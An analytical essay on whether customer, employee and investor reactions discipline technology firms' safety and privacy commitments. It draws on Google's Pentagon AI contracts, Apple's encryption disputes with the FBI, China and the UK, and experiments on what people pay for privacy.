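# Do public and employee reactions discipline safety commitments at technology firms?

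## What it would take for a reaction to discipline a firm

Technology firms sometimes promise publicly not to build a certain product, or not to sell it for certain purposes. A firm may rule out work on weapons, refuse to break the encryption on its own phones, or promise to pause an AI system that does badly in a safety test. Courts enforce few of these promises. Whether a firm keeps one depends in part on whether it expects customers to leave, staff to resign or investors to sell if it doesn't. Governments can also influence the decision, because they buy a great deal of technology and sometimes want the promise dropped.

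Google has twice had to decide whether to keep a US military contract that its employees protested. After thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage (The Intercept, 2018). In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and it kept that contract despite another staff letter (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Why did protest change Google's decision in 2018 but not in 2026, and which outcome should an AI laboratory expect now?

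A *restriction* is a firm's stated limit on what it will build, sell or allow its product to be used for. A *safety commitment* is broader and covers any public promise to limit a danger from the firm's products, including promises about testing or pausing. A reaction *disciplines* a commitment when the harm the firm expects from it makes the firm keep a promise it would otherwise have dropped. A firm that keeps a promise because its founders believe in it has not been disciplined, nor has one that breaks its promise despite a month of angry headlines. *Backlash* means action against a firm's decision in which customers, employees or investors give something up, such as by cancelling a subscription or resigning. Disapproval in a poll doesn't count, because the respondent gives up nothing.

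### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is typical of markets, where customers can switch to a competitor without explaining why. Voice is closer to politics and includes petitions, open letters and awkward questions at staff meetings. Managers can't tell from a drop in subscriptions alone whether customers object to a contract or just prefer a rival's new model. A petition makes the grievance clear, but managers can't tell from it whether anyone will act on that grievance.

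People often try voice first. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months arguing inside the company against its Pentagon contract. He raised it with senior colleagues and drafted proposed limits for government AI contracts. He then left, and published an account of the attempt, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, began with something between voice and exit. The day after Google announced the contract in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. In October, with the contract still in force, she resigned with an internal letter urging colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

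Management can make it harder for employees to speak up. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' position. This is one former employee's view, but it is plausible, because an employer that is already cutting staff has less reason to fear resignations.

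Employees, customers and investors have different kinds of leverage. A specialised researcher may be hard to replace, so a few departures can hurt a firm, and it may concede before they happen. Losing one customer hardly affects a firm, but customers can leave in large numbers, and a monthly subscription makes leaving easy. They can also reward a firm by buying from it because of its stand (a *buycott*). Investors can sell their shares or press the board. But their interests may well conflict with the protesters', since a shareholder who expects a protest over a government contract to fade will still want the contract.

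### When keeping a promise pays

The standard economic account of promises that no court enforces is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, a firm promises good quality to buyers who can't check before they pay. The firm can deliver what it promised, or make something cheaper and charge the same price. Klein and Leffler assume that managers care only about wealth, not honesty. They also assume the harshest possible punishment. If the firm cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never forget, and the firm loses all its future sales of the high-quality good.

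Even this does not keep the firm honest under perfect competition, where the price just covers the average cost of production. An honest firm then earns nothing extra on its future sales, so it loses nothing by forfeiting them and will cheat. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality. The promise becomes believable only when the price is far enough above the costs the firm could recover by leaving the business. That margin gives the firm a continuing stream of economic rents, and the firm keeps its promise if the present value of those rents exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

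Suppose an honest firm earns a rent Q every period and the interest rate is r. The stream is worth Q/r today. A firm that cheats collects a single gain C at the end of the first period, worth C/(1 + r) today. Honesty pays as long as

C/Q < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5 percent per period, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating would be profitable only if the one-off gain were more than 21 times the firm's regular rent. That is strong discipline, but it assumes that buyers never come back. Klein and Leffler note that if some buyers forget, or new ones arrive who never heard of the breach, the firm gains more by cheating and the premium has to rise.

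The firm stands to lose rents, which are much smaller than sales. If a boycott removes $100 million of revenue on which the firm earned a thin margin, it loses only that margin. An AI company that loses free users may even save money for a while, because answering their questions uses computing power. The breadth of the reaction also matters. Klein and Leffler observe that a diversified firm has more at stake if disappointed buyers cut back on its entire product line. For Google, that would mean people giving up search, email and phones over a contract for Gemini, which would be a large sacrifice.

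The logic also fails for a firm that has no future sales to protect. If everyone knows which period will be the firm's last, it will cheat in that period whatever the premium, buyers will stop paying for quality in the period before, and so on back to the first period. The arrangement can survive if the end date is uncertain. A laboratory that expected the next generation of AI to settle the whole market would be close to the last-period case, since it would care little about its reputation after that.

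A bigger difficulty in applying the model to restrictions on use is that Klein and Leffler's buyers leave because they received a worse product. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because the maker has signed with the military has no such complaint about the chatbot. The customer gives up something by leaving, the benefit goes to strangers, and one cancellation changes nothing, so customers are tempted to leave the protest to others. Share prices offer some evidence that it matters who is harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo studied announcements by the British financial regulator that it had penalised a firm. Where the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the firm, such as its customers or investors, the firm's market value fell on average by nine times the financial penalty. The announcement had no effect on the share price where the misconduct had hurt only third parties, as with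 money laundering.

Their evidence comes from British firms under financial regulation and doesn't establish how chatbot users behave, but it suggests that the public will defend some restrictions more than others. A ban on domestic surveillance protects people who are also customers and so have a selfish reason to care about it, while a ban on autonomous weapons mostly protects people abroad who will never buy anything from the firm. If the pattern carries over, dropping the surveillance ban should cost the firm more than dropping the weapons ban.

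### Adding the government, and the time it takes people to forget

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm gains from breaking a promise because production becomes cheaper, whereas in the disputes over military AI the gain comes from a government that wants the promise broken. The government can offer a contract worth G to the firm and penalise refusal at a cost of S to the firm, and both give the firm more reason to break its promise.

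Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the penalty, S, is real. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". That designation bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and from contractors' work on them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Other firms negotiating with the Pentagon now have some idea of how large S can be.

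On the other side is the expected loss from a reaction. Let p be the chance that people notice the breach, and b the profit the firm loses per month at the start. Reactions fade, and the simplest way to describe this is with a *half-life*, h: the number of months in which the monthly loss shrinks to half its first size. After t months the firm is losing b × 2^(−t/h) per month. Adding this up over all future time gives b × h / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. With R for any reward the firm gets for standing firm, such as a buycott or easier recruitment, the promise holds if

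p × b × h / ln 2 + R > G + S.

An invented example shows how the outcome depends on the reaction's half-life, h. Everyone notices the breach (p = 1), the firm at first loses $50 million of profit a month, the contract and the penalty together come to $200 million, and there is no reward. If the half-life is one month, the total loss is about $72 million and the firm breaks its promise. If it is twelve months, the loss is about $866 million and the firm keeps its promise. The break-even half-life is about 2.8 months. The table adds a case with only an even chance that anyone notices.

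| Half-life of the reaction | Expected loss if p = 1 | Expected loss if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $72 million: breaks | $36 million: breaks |
| 3 months | $216 million: holds | $108 million: breaks |
| 6 months | $433 million: holds | $216 million: holds |
| 12 months | $866 million: holds | $433 million: holds |

The formula multiplies the size of the first loss by the half-life, so the two count equally. A reaction that is twice as large but fades twice as fast costs the firm the same amount. Press coverage of a boycott, however, concentrates on its size in the first week.

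The formula leaves out interest, which makes little difference for short reactions. At 5 percent a year, the twelve-month figure falls from $866 million to about $807 million. Interest matters much more if some customers never come back. Suppose the half-life is again one month, but a tenth of the initial loss is permanent. That tenth is $5 million a month, which at 5 percent a year has a present value of $1.2 billion, far more than the rest of the reaction and six times what the government has offered. A quick recovery in sales is therefore weaker evidence that the reaction failed if sales stay slightly below their old level, and a small permanent loss is hard to detect in sales data.

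The chance of notice, p, deserves more attention than it gets. Even with a half-life of twelve months, the invented firm breaks its promise if p is below about 23 percent. Outsiders can detect a broken promise about phone encryption fairly easily, because researchers can take the phone apart. Few people can see what a model does on a classified network. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May 2026 that many colleagues did not even know about the Pentagon contract. Promises about testing have a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. Only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations, and two for sharing information with governments. The study recommends clearly defined commitments and ways for the public to verify them. Verification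 raises p without requiring anyone to care more than they already do.

The firm doesn't know any of these quantities when it decides. Managers have to guess the half-life, and their best guide is what happened to other firms. If they have watched several boycotts end within weeks, they will expect the next one to be just as short, and a reaction that would have lasted a year won't deter them. This is a reason to care about old cases that had nothing to do with AI.

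### Three traps in the evidence

The most common mistake is to treat poll answers as if they were purchases. Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they would do, from *revealed preference*, what their purchases or departures show. A survey respondent can defend a principle without giving anything up, but a customer who cancels loses a product, has to find another and may have to move years of files or conversations. Polls are still good evidence of what people think, and they may matter to politicians, but they don't measure lost profit, which is the b in the formula.

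Even with real sales data, timing makes the effect of a reaction hard to measure. Suppose an app was already adding 8 percent more users each month, and it adds 10 percent in the month after its maker takes a popular stand. At most two points of that growth are due to the stand, and perhaps less if the maker also released a better model or bought advertising that month. Press reports tend to attribute the full 10 percent to the stand. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of how the firm would have done without the dispute, based on its own earlier trend or on similar firms that stayed out of it.

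The last trap is harder to avoid because it concerns firms that never provoked a reaction. In Klein and Leffler's model, nobody cheats in equilibrium, because everyone can work out in advance when cheating would be profitable and the threat of losing future sales deters it. Real markets are messier, but the same problem arises. If fear of customers or staff stopped a firm from dropping a restriction, there was no scandal or boycott, and probably no record outside a few meetings. The visible cases therefore lean towards firms that thought they could withstand the reaction, and counting only those cases will make discipline look weaker than it is. But crediting public pressure whenever a firm kept its promise would be just as wrong, since some firms never wanted to break it and others never had an offer that made breaking it worthwhile.

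### Four questions for each case

Much of what the formula asks for will be missing in any real dispute. Firms rarely publish the profit they lost to a boycott, and nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly what a government threatened. Four questions still get at most of it:

1. Who acted? Customers, employees and investors have different leverage, and a protest by one group says little about the others.
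2. How much moved? This means sales, users, staff or money, measured against what would have happened anyway. Signatures and poll answers belong in a separate column.
3. How long did it last? Figures from the first weeks can't answer this, and later figures are often missing because reporters have moved on.
4. What remains of the restriction? A firm may cancel one contract and keep the right to sign the next. In 2018 Google gave up Maven without committing itself to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept reported at the time.

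## Apple and the FBI in 2016, and Apple's encryption since

Phone encryption protects the people who buy the phone, so it should be one of the easier restrictions for customers to defend. The usual example is Apple, which in February 2016 publicly refused to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by a mass murderer. The government dropped the case six weeks later. There is only thin evidence for the common view that the market rewarded Apple for its stand. That view also leaves out the next decade, in which Apple gave up encryption protections in some places and added them in others.

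### What the FBI wanted

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer, the county health department, had given him for work. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but not the passcode. Guessing it was risky because Farook might have switched on an iPhone setting that destroys the key to the data after ten wrong guesses.

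On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI. Under the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), Apple's assistance had to disable the auto-erase setting, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically instead of tapping them in, and remove the delays the software added between wrong guesses. In practice, Apple would have to write a special version of its operating system.

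A short passcode is weak without those limits. According to Apple's security guide at the time, the phone itself took about 80 milliseconds to process each guess. At that speed, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

Under the order, Apple would build the phone's unique identifier into the software so that it ran only on Farook's phone. Apple could also keep the phone at its own premises while the FBI sent in passcode guesses remotely.

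The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help investigators record the numbers dialled from a line. The US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California relied on that ruling in its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016). The office argued that Apple was closely connected to the matter because its software was keeping investigators out, that the work wouldn't burden the company unreasonably, and that investigators could not carry out the search without its help.

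### The arguments on each side

Apple answered in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). Apple called the software a backdoor and compared it to a master key, because anyone who obtained the technique could use it on other phones. Its legal argument was that if a court could order Apple to write this software, a later court could order it to write software that intercepted messages or switched on a phone's microphone. Apple added that it had already given the FBI the data it held and had made its engineers available to advise.

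Prosecutors replied that the order concerned one phone and that the software could stay in Apple's custody. They said Apple had complied with many earlier orders under the same Act for phones running older software, and had disputed none until the year before. They attributed its refusal to "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". In *We Could Not Look the Survivors in the Eye*, FBI director James Comey (2016) argued that the American people should settle the conflict between privacy and safety, rather than the FBI or "corporations that sell stuff for a living".

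Both sides were partly right about security. The software as ordered would have run on only one phone, but Apple would have had to guard it and repeat the work for each new order. Apple had the better argument about precedent. Comey wrote on 21 February that the case wasn't about setting a precedent, but by 1 March he was telling Congress that a final ruling could be "potentially precedential", a shift that Fortune (2016) noted. The government already had similar requests pending. A related story listed under The Intercept's *FBI Director Admits Apple Case Could Be a Game Changer* (2016) was about a court filing that revealed twelve other requests.

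The prosecutors meant their remark about marketing as a criticism. But if they were right about Apple's motive, customers did discipline the company, which refused because it expected them to object if it helped. Apple had made a similar point in October 2015, when it resisted a request to open a different phone and told a New York court that helping would probably damage its reputation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. That statement falls short of admitting the motive, because courts weigh the burden on the firm when they apply the Act, which gave Apple's lawyers good reason to list every possible harm.

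### How the case ended

No court in California decided whether Apple or the government was right. In New York, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled for Apple on 29 February, finding that the Act didn't authorise the order the government sought, and the government appealed. In California, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other technology firms filed briefs supporting Apple, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. On 21 March, the government asked the court to delay a hearing because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported that it had got into the phone and withdrew its case, and on 29 March Judge Pym cancelled her order.

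The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) concluded that the FBI had not misled Congress about needing Apple's help, since it had no way to unlock the phone when Comey testified. But one FBI unit had only just started asking vendors for help when prosecutors went to court, and the head of that unit knew of a vendor that was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. After the vendor succeeded, the head of the unit responsible for the phone "was definitely not happy" that the legal case couldn't continue. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that a senior FBI official had regarded the phone as "the poster child case" for the wider fight over encryption. The phone turned out to contain only information about Farook's work.

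Apple kept its restriction in large part because of the vendor. It never had to choose between obeying a final ruling and defying one, and nobody knows what it would have done. The government also had no contract to offer Apple in return for complying. While the case was in the courts, Apple's refusal brought legal fees and some hostile publicity, including a call for a boycott from Donald Trump, who was then running for the Republican nomination.

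### What people told pollsters

Two pollsters asked about the dispute in the same week and got opposite results. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* reported that 51 percent of 1,002 adults interviewed by telephone between 18 and 21 February thought Apple should unlock the phone, while 38 percent thought it should not. Ipsos polled people online for Reuters between 19 and 23 February. Its *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016) reported that 46 percent of the 1,284 people who answered the question about the dispute sided with Apple and 35 percent sided against it.

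Pew told respondents, in random order, that the FBI had called access to the iPhone an important part of its investigation and that Apple had warned that unlocking it could compromise other users' security. Pew then asked whether Apple "should" or "should not" unlock the phone. Ipsos mentioned the attack but gave only Apple's reasons, which were that it might have to help in future cases unrelated to national security and that hackers might benefit. Ipsos then asked whether people agreed with "Apple's decision to oppose the court order".

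Techdirt's *The Way You Ask The Questions Matters* (2016), written by a supporter of Apple, criticised both polls for wrongly implying that Apple could simply unlock the phone. The FBI wanted Apple to build a weakened operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode. The criticism is fair, and it makes the polls weaker evidence, since many respondents were probably judging a request the FBI hadn't made.

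The wording probably explains much of the gap between the polls, but the samples also differed because one pollster surveyed people by telephone and the other used an online panel. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

Other answers in the Ipsos poll suggest that many people hadn't settled on a view. Forty-six percent backed Apple's refusal, but 46 percent also agreed that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terrorism. Fifty-five percent thought the government would use the ability to unlock phones to spy on iPhone users.

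The opinions of Apple's own customers mattered most to the company, and they were almost evenly split. Among the 333 iPhone owners in Pew's sample, 47 percent wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 43 percent didn't, a gap that could easily be chance in a group that small. Apple's refusal was therefore not clearly popular even among people who had bought its phones. Most of them had probably heard about the dispute, since three-quarters of all the adults Pew interviewed had heard at least a little about the court order, a large share for a dispute about passcode software.

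### What people said they would buy

Some polls asked about buying, which is a little closer to what a firm cares about. In a six-hour poll, apparently run on 22 February 2016, the polling firm CivicScience asked 2,417 American adults how Apple's policy of keeping user data encrypted would affect their next phone purchase. Most said it would make no difference. A month later, Morning Consult got a similar answer from 2,001 US residents (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Apple's Fight With the FBI Isn't Keeping People From Wanting an iPhone*). In early April, Morning Consult asked more than 2,000 registered voters about the FBI's success in opening the phone without Apple (Reisinger, 2016, *FBI's iPhone Crack Has Scared You Silly*).

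| Date of poll | What respondents were reacting to | More likely to buy an iPhone | Less likely | No effect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Apple's policy of encrypting user data | 21% | 14% | 55% | 11% |
| 18–21 March | Apple's dispute with the FBI | 19% | not reported | 51% | not reported |
| 1–3 April | The FBI opening the phone without Apple | 22% | nearly a third | not reported | 21% |

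CivicScience called its result a "clear net win" for iPhone sales. It based this on only the respondents who reported some effect, of whom 45 percent were more likely to buy an iPhone and 31 percent less likely. The calculation is correct, but leaving out those who answered "no effect" makes the effect look larger than it is, since the lead among everyone surveyed was seven points. Also, a person who is "more likely" to buy an iPhone may have already been planning to buy one.

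Kokalitcheva joked that Apple's supposed marketing strategy seemed to be working, because 19 percent were more likely to buy. That can't be judged without knowing how many were less likely to buy. The remaining 30 percent could have been mostly undecided or mostly put off.

The April poll makes all these answers harder to trust. That month's news was bad for Apple, because the FBI had shown that an outsider could break into one of its phones. Yet 22 percent said the news made them more likely to buy an iPhone, about the same share as after Apple refused to help. The groups and the questions differed, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it looks as if roughly a fifth of Americans will say they are more likely to buy an iPhone whatever the pollster has just told them about it. They may only be saying that they like Apple. Politics also seems to have affected the answers, as Reisinger noted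 that liberals were far more likely than conservatives to say they would buy.

### Sales and the share price

Apple reported selling 51.2 million iPhones from January to March 2016, down from 61.2 million a year earlier, and its total revenue fell from $58.0 billion to $50.6 billion. Apple had told investors on 26 January, three weeks before the court order, to expect revenue of $50 billion to $53 billion, so the FBI dispute does not explain the decline. The year before, Apple had been selling the iPhone 6, its first with a larger screen, and many people who wanted a larger iPhone had already bought one.

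Apple's revenue that quarter was within the range it had forecast before the dispute, so the dispute did not greatly raise or lower it. A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. If the dispute had raised iPhone sales by 1 percent, Apple would have sold about half a million more phones, worth some $330 million at the average price. That is a large sum, but it would not be noticeable next to a fall of ten million phones and a forecast with a $3 billion range.

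Looking at sales over a longer period doesn't help. People keep a phone for two years or more, so a customer who was impressed in February 2016 might not have bought another iPhone until 2018. By then Apple had released several new models, and Samsung had withdrawn a rival phone because its batteries caught fire. Nobody could separate the effect of the court case from the effects of these other events using sales totals alone.

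Share prices react faster. On 17 February, the first trading day after the order, Apple's shares rose about 1.5 percent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about 1.6 percent. Investors therefore treated Apple's refusal as neither good nor bad news. Between the order and the government's withdrawal on 28 March, Apple gained about 9 percent and the index about 7, a difference well within the normal variation of a single share over six weeks.

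There is little evidence that the market rewarded Apple beyond what people said about their next phone. But Apple also suffered no visible loss after refusing to help investigate a terrorist attack, even though most Americans in Pew's poll thought it should help and a presidential candidate called for a boycott. A firm deciding whether to hold a restriction could reasonably conclude that public anger at a refusal may do it little harm, even if it also gains little from public gratitude.

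### The backups that Apple could still read

Throughout the dispute, Apple held keys to much of its customers' data. The passcode protected what was on the phone, but Apple kept the encryption keys for copies the phone sent to iCloud, its online storage service, so it could read them and hand them over in response to a valid legal demand. The FBI had already obtained Farook's backups this way, but the last one dated from 19 October 2015, six weeks before the attack. Comey told Congress that investigators had made a mistake in the first 24 hours, when the county, at the FBI's request, took steps that stopped the phone from making a new backup. He said the FBI would have needed Apple's help anyway.

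Apple planned to close this gap by offering end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups, so that only the customer would hold the key. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had told the FBI about the plan more than two years earlier, and that the FBI had objected in private. When the two sides discussed phone security the year after Apple told the FBI, Apple had dropped the plan. Six sources from the FBI and Apple told Reuters that the plan had been dropped, but Reuters could not determine why. *Apple Abandoned Plans for Encrypted iCloud Backup after FBI Complained*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), quotes the report at length.

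One former Apple employee told Reuters that the company dropped its plan for end-to-end encrypted iCloud backups because it worried about being publicly criticized for protecting criminals, being sued and provoking new laws against encryption. "They decided they weren't going to poke the bear anymore," the employee said, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Dropped Plans for End-to-End Encrypted iCloud Backups After FBI Objected*. If that is right, Apple's victory in 2016 made it more cautious about another dispute.

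Another, more ordinary explanation is that people forget their passwords, and Apple can't recover their photos without a key. A commenter on Schneier's post cited a report by the website iMore that this kind of encryption had caused customers more trouble than it prevented. Apple could have acted for both reasons. One employee's account makes FBI pressure a plausible cause but doesn't establish it.

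Whatever Apple's reason for dropping the plan, customers couldn't punish it at the time. Apple hadn't announced the plan, so dropping it broke no public promise, and few people knew about it. When Apple made the decision, the chance that customers would notice was close to zero. Reuters reported the decision two years later.

### China

Apple openly made a larger concession in China. A Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required firms to store certain data inside the country. In February 2018 Apple handed the operation of mainland Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. It also began keeping the encryption keys for those accounts in China, so Chinese authorities could demand data through their own courts instead of American ones. Apple said that it, not its partner, controlled the keys. It also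 said that it had argued against the law, and that the alternative was to stop offering iCloud in China.

Amnesty International campaigned against the move, but Apple went ahead. The same partner still ran the service in November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The incentives were very different from those in the San Bernardino case. Greater China, which in Apple's accounts includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in nearly a fifth of the company's sales in 2018, and the Chinese government could make business there difficult. Chinese customers who objected had no obvious way to punish Apple, because any other cloud service in the country would be under the same law. American and European customers could have objected on their behalf, but they had little selfish reason to, since their own data hadn't moved.

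### The photo-scanning plan

In 2021 Apple itself proposed to weaken its customers' privacy, and this time protest worked. On 5 August it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints of known illegal images supplied by child-protection organisations. Apple's staff would look at the matching images only after about 30 matches, and would then report the customer to an American clearing house for such cases.

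Apple argued that checking photos on customers' phones was more private than searching everyone's photos on its own servers, because Apple would learn nothing about customers whose photos didn't match its list of forbidden images. Critics worried that the same system could search for other images, and that a government might demand that Apple add political pictures to the list. Apple promised to refuse. Many security researchers found this promise odd, because Apple had argued in 2016 that a tool of this kind, once it existed, could not be kept to a single use.

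More than 90 civil-society groups signed a letter against the plan, and some of Apple's own employees objected internally. Apple postponed the plan on 3 September, less than a month after announcing it and shortly before launching a new iPhone. It cited feedback from customers, researchers and campaigners. In December 2022, Apple told *Wired* that it had abandoned the plan.

This is one of the clearer successes for voice, in Hirschman's sense. Very few of the protesters gave anything up, and there is no sign that iPhone sales suffered. But Apple had little to lose by giving way. No law required the scanning and no government was offering a contract for it, so even a modest fear of damage to its reputation could be enough to change the decision. Child-protection groups lost something they wanted and complained, but they had less power over Apple than a court or a large customer has. Apple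 may also have come to agree with its critics, since it later made much the same argument about expanding surveillance.

### Advanced Data Protection and the British order

On the day Apple dropped its scanning plan, it announced Advanced Data Protection, the encryption it had shelved several years earlier. The feature is off by default. Customers who turn it on hold the only keys to their iCloud backups, photos, notes and most other files, although Apple still keeps keys for email, contacts and calendars. They must first set up a recovery key or a trusted contact, because Apple can't restore their data if they lose access. The feature launched in the United States in December 2022 and in other countries early the next year.

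British customers could switch on Advanced Data Protection for about two years. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the UK government had given Apple a "technical capability notice", an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that makes a company maintain the ability to help investigators. The government would neither confirm nor deny this. In February 2025 Apple stopped new users in Britain from switching on the feature. Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) notes that Apple could not publicly explain why until November 2026.

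Apple still tells British customers that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. Taken literally, withdrawing the feature is consistent with that promise, because Apple didn't secretly weaken the encryption while letting people believe it was intact. But the government gets much of what it wanted, because Apple keeps the keys to the accounts of anyone who can't switch the feature on. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing it. Because the notice's details are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal fully satisfies it.

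Apple went to court, as it had in 2016. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate case that campaigners brought in March 2025. The US government also applied pressure. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about with China. The UK reportedly withdrew its first notice and issued a second, believed to cover only British users.

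On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the UK government had given Apple an encryption notice. They found that the government hadn't shown that admitting this would harm national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, the judges thought anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about it. They didn't decide whether the notice is lawful. A hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027, and much of the evidence will stay secret.

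The government defends the notice on the grounds Comey gave in 2016. A spokesperson told Martin that judges can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the online world should be no different. The notice only requires Apple to maintain an ability it has used to help the police for years. The spokesperson said elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies".

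### Publicity and legal power

The backup plan, the San Bernardino case and the scanning plan fit a pattern in which Apple held firm when the public was watching and gave way when it wasn't. The Chinese and British cases don't fit, because Apple's Chinese arrangement was public from the start and the British order was an open secret within weeks.

The law explains these two cases better. In 2016 the FBI relied on a very old, general statute, one judge had already refused to read it that broadly, and Apple had a real chance of winning. Britain and China had modern laws written to give the state this kind of power. A customer reaction would have to be enormous before a firm defied such a law or left the country. Switching phones may not help the customer, since the government could use the same powers against the new phone's maker.

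Britain could provide better evidence about customers than the 2016 dispute did. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection there in February 2025 but kept it in other countries, so a researcher could compare the iPhone's share of British phone sales with its share in similar markets before and after the withdrawal. The difference may be tiny if few people ever switched the feature on. Britons who already had it could still use it in November 2026, but the anoni.net community reports that they will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, and Apple had not yet set a deadline. Their response may be a better test, because they went to some trouble to protect their data. If even they stay with Apple, it will be hard to argue that customers defend encryption by leaving.

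## Whether customers pay for privacy

An iPhone owner who wants to punish Apple over encryption has to buy a different phone and learn to use it, so even owners who care may stay with Apple. Economists have tested easier choices by offering privacy for a dollar or two and seeing whether people buy it. If people do, a firm can expect some reward for restraint. But people who won't pay even a dollar to protect themselves seem unlikely to give up a good product to protect strangers.

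### What people paid in experiments

The most encouraging result for a firm that protects privacy comes from a laboratory study at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) gave each participant $45 to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator online, at about $15 each. Participants used their own credit cards and kept the change. The search engine listed the cheapest shop first, and that shop had no privacy rating. The next three shops each charged roughly 25 cents more than the one before and offered better privacy. One group saw the privacy ratings as a row of green boxes. The researchers told a second group that the boxes showed accessibility for people with impaired sight, and showed a third group no boxes.

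People who saw the privacy ratings paid about 4 percent more than people who saw no boxes, an average of 59 cents extra for the batteries and 62 cents extra for the vibrator. Without ratings, about four in five bought from the cheapest shop. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) reports that, in the journal version of the study, 47.4 percent of those who saw ratings bought their batteries from the most private shop, compared with 5.6 percent of those who did not. The accessibility boxes had no clear effect, so the colour and position of the boxes don't explain the result.

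The 2007 version used only 48 complete sets of answers, and the researchers had screened out the eighth of volunteers who worried least about privacy. Participants were also spending money they had just received. The average may instead be too low, because it leaves out nine people who refused to buy the vibrator at all. Some may simply have disliked the product, but others may have valued their privacy at far more than 62 cents.

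Acquisti, one of the researchers on that project, later got a much less clear-cut result. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. The four main groups all chose between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. A woman who valued anonymity at more than $2 should therefore have taken the $10 card however the researchers presented the choice.

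| How the researchers made the offer | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the $10 card, then offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Offered both, describing the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Offered both, describing the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the $12 card, then offered a swap | 9.7% |

About half the women turned down $2 to keep their purchases private, but only a tenth gave up $2 to make them private. Swapping cards took no effort, because both bins were within reach. The order in which the cards were described seems to have mattered too, although that difference was only borderline significant. An economist who had run just one version could have concluded that shoppers care a lot about privacy or that they hardly care at all, depending on the version.

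The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017), a study of undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2014 a student club offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. During sign-up, students were asked for friends' email addresses, and half were offered a free pizza to share if they named three friends. Among students who were asked both with and without the pizza offer, 5 percent gave only invalid addresses without it and 2.5 percent did so with it. Students who had said they valued privacy changed their behavior for the pizza about as often as the rest.

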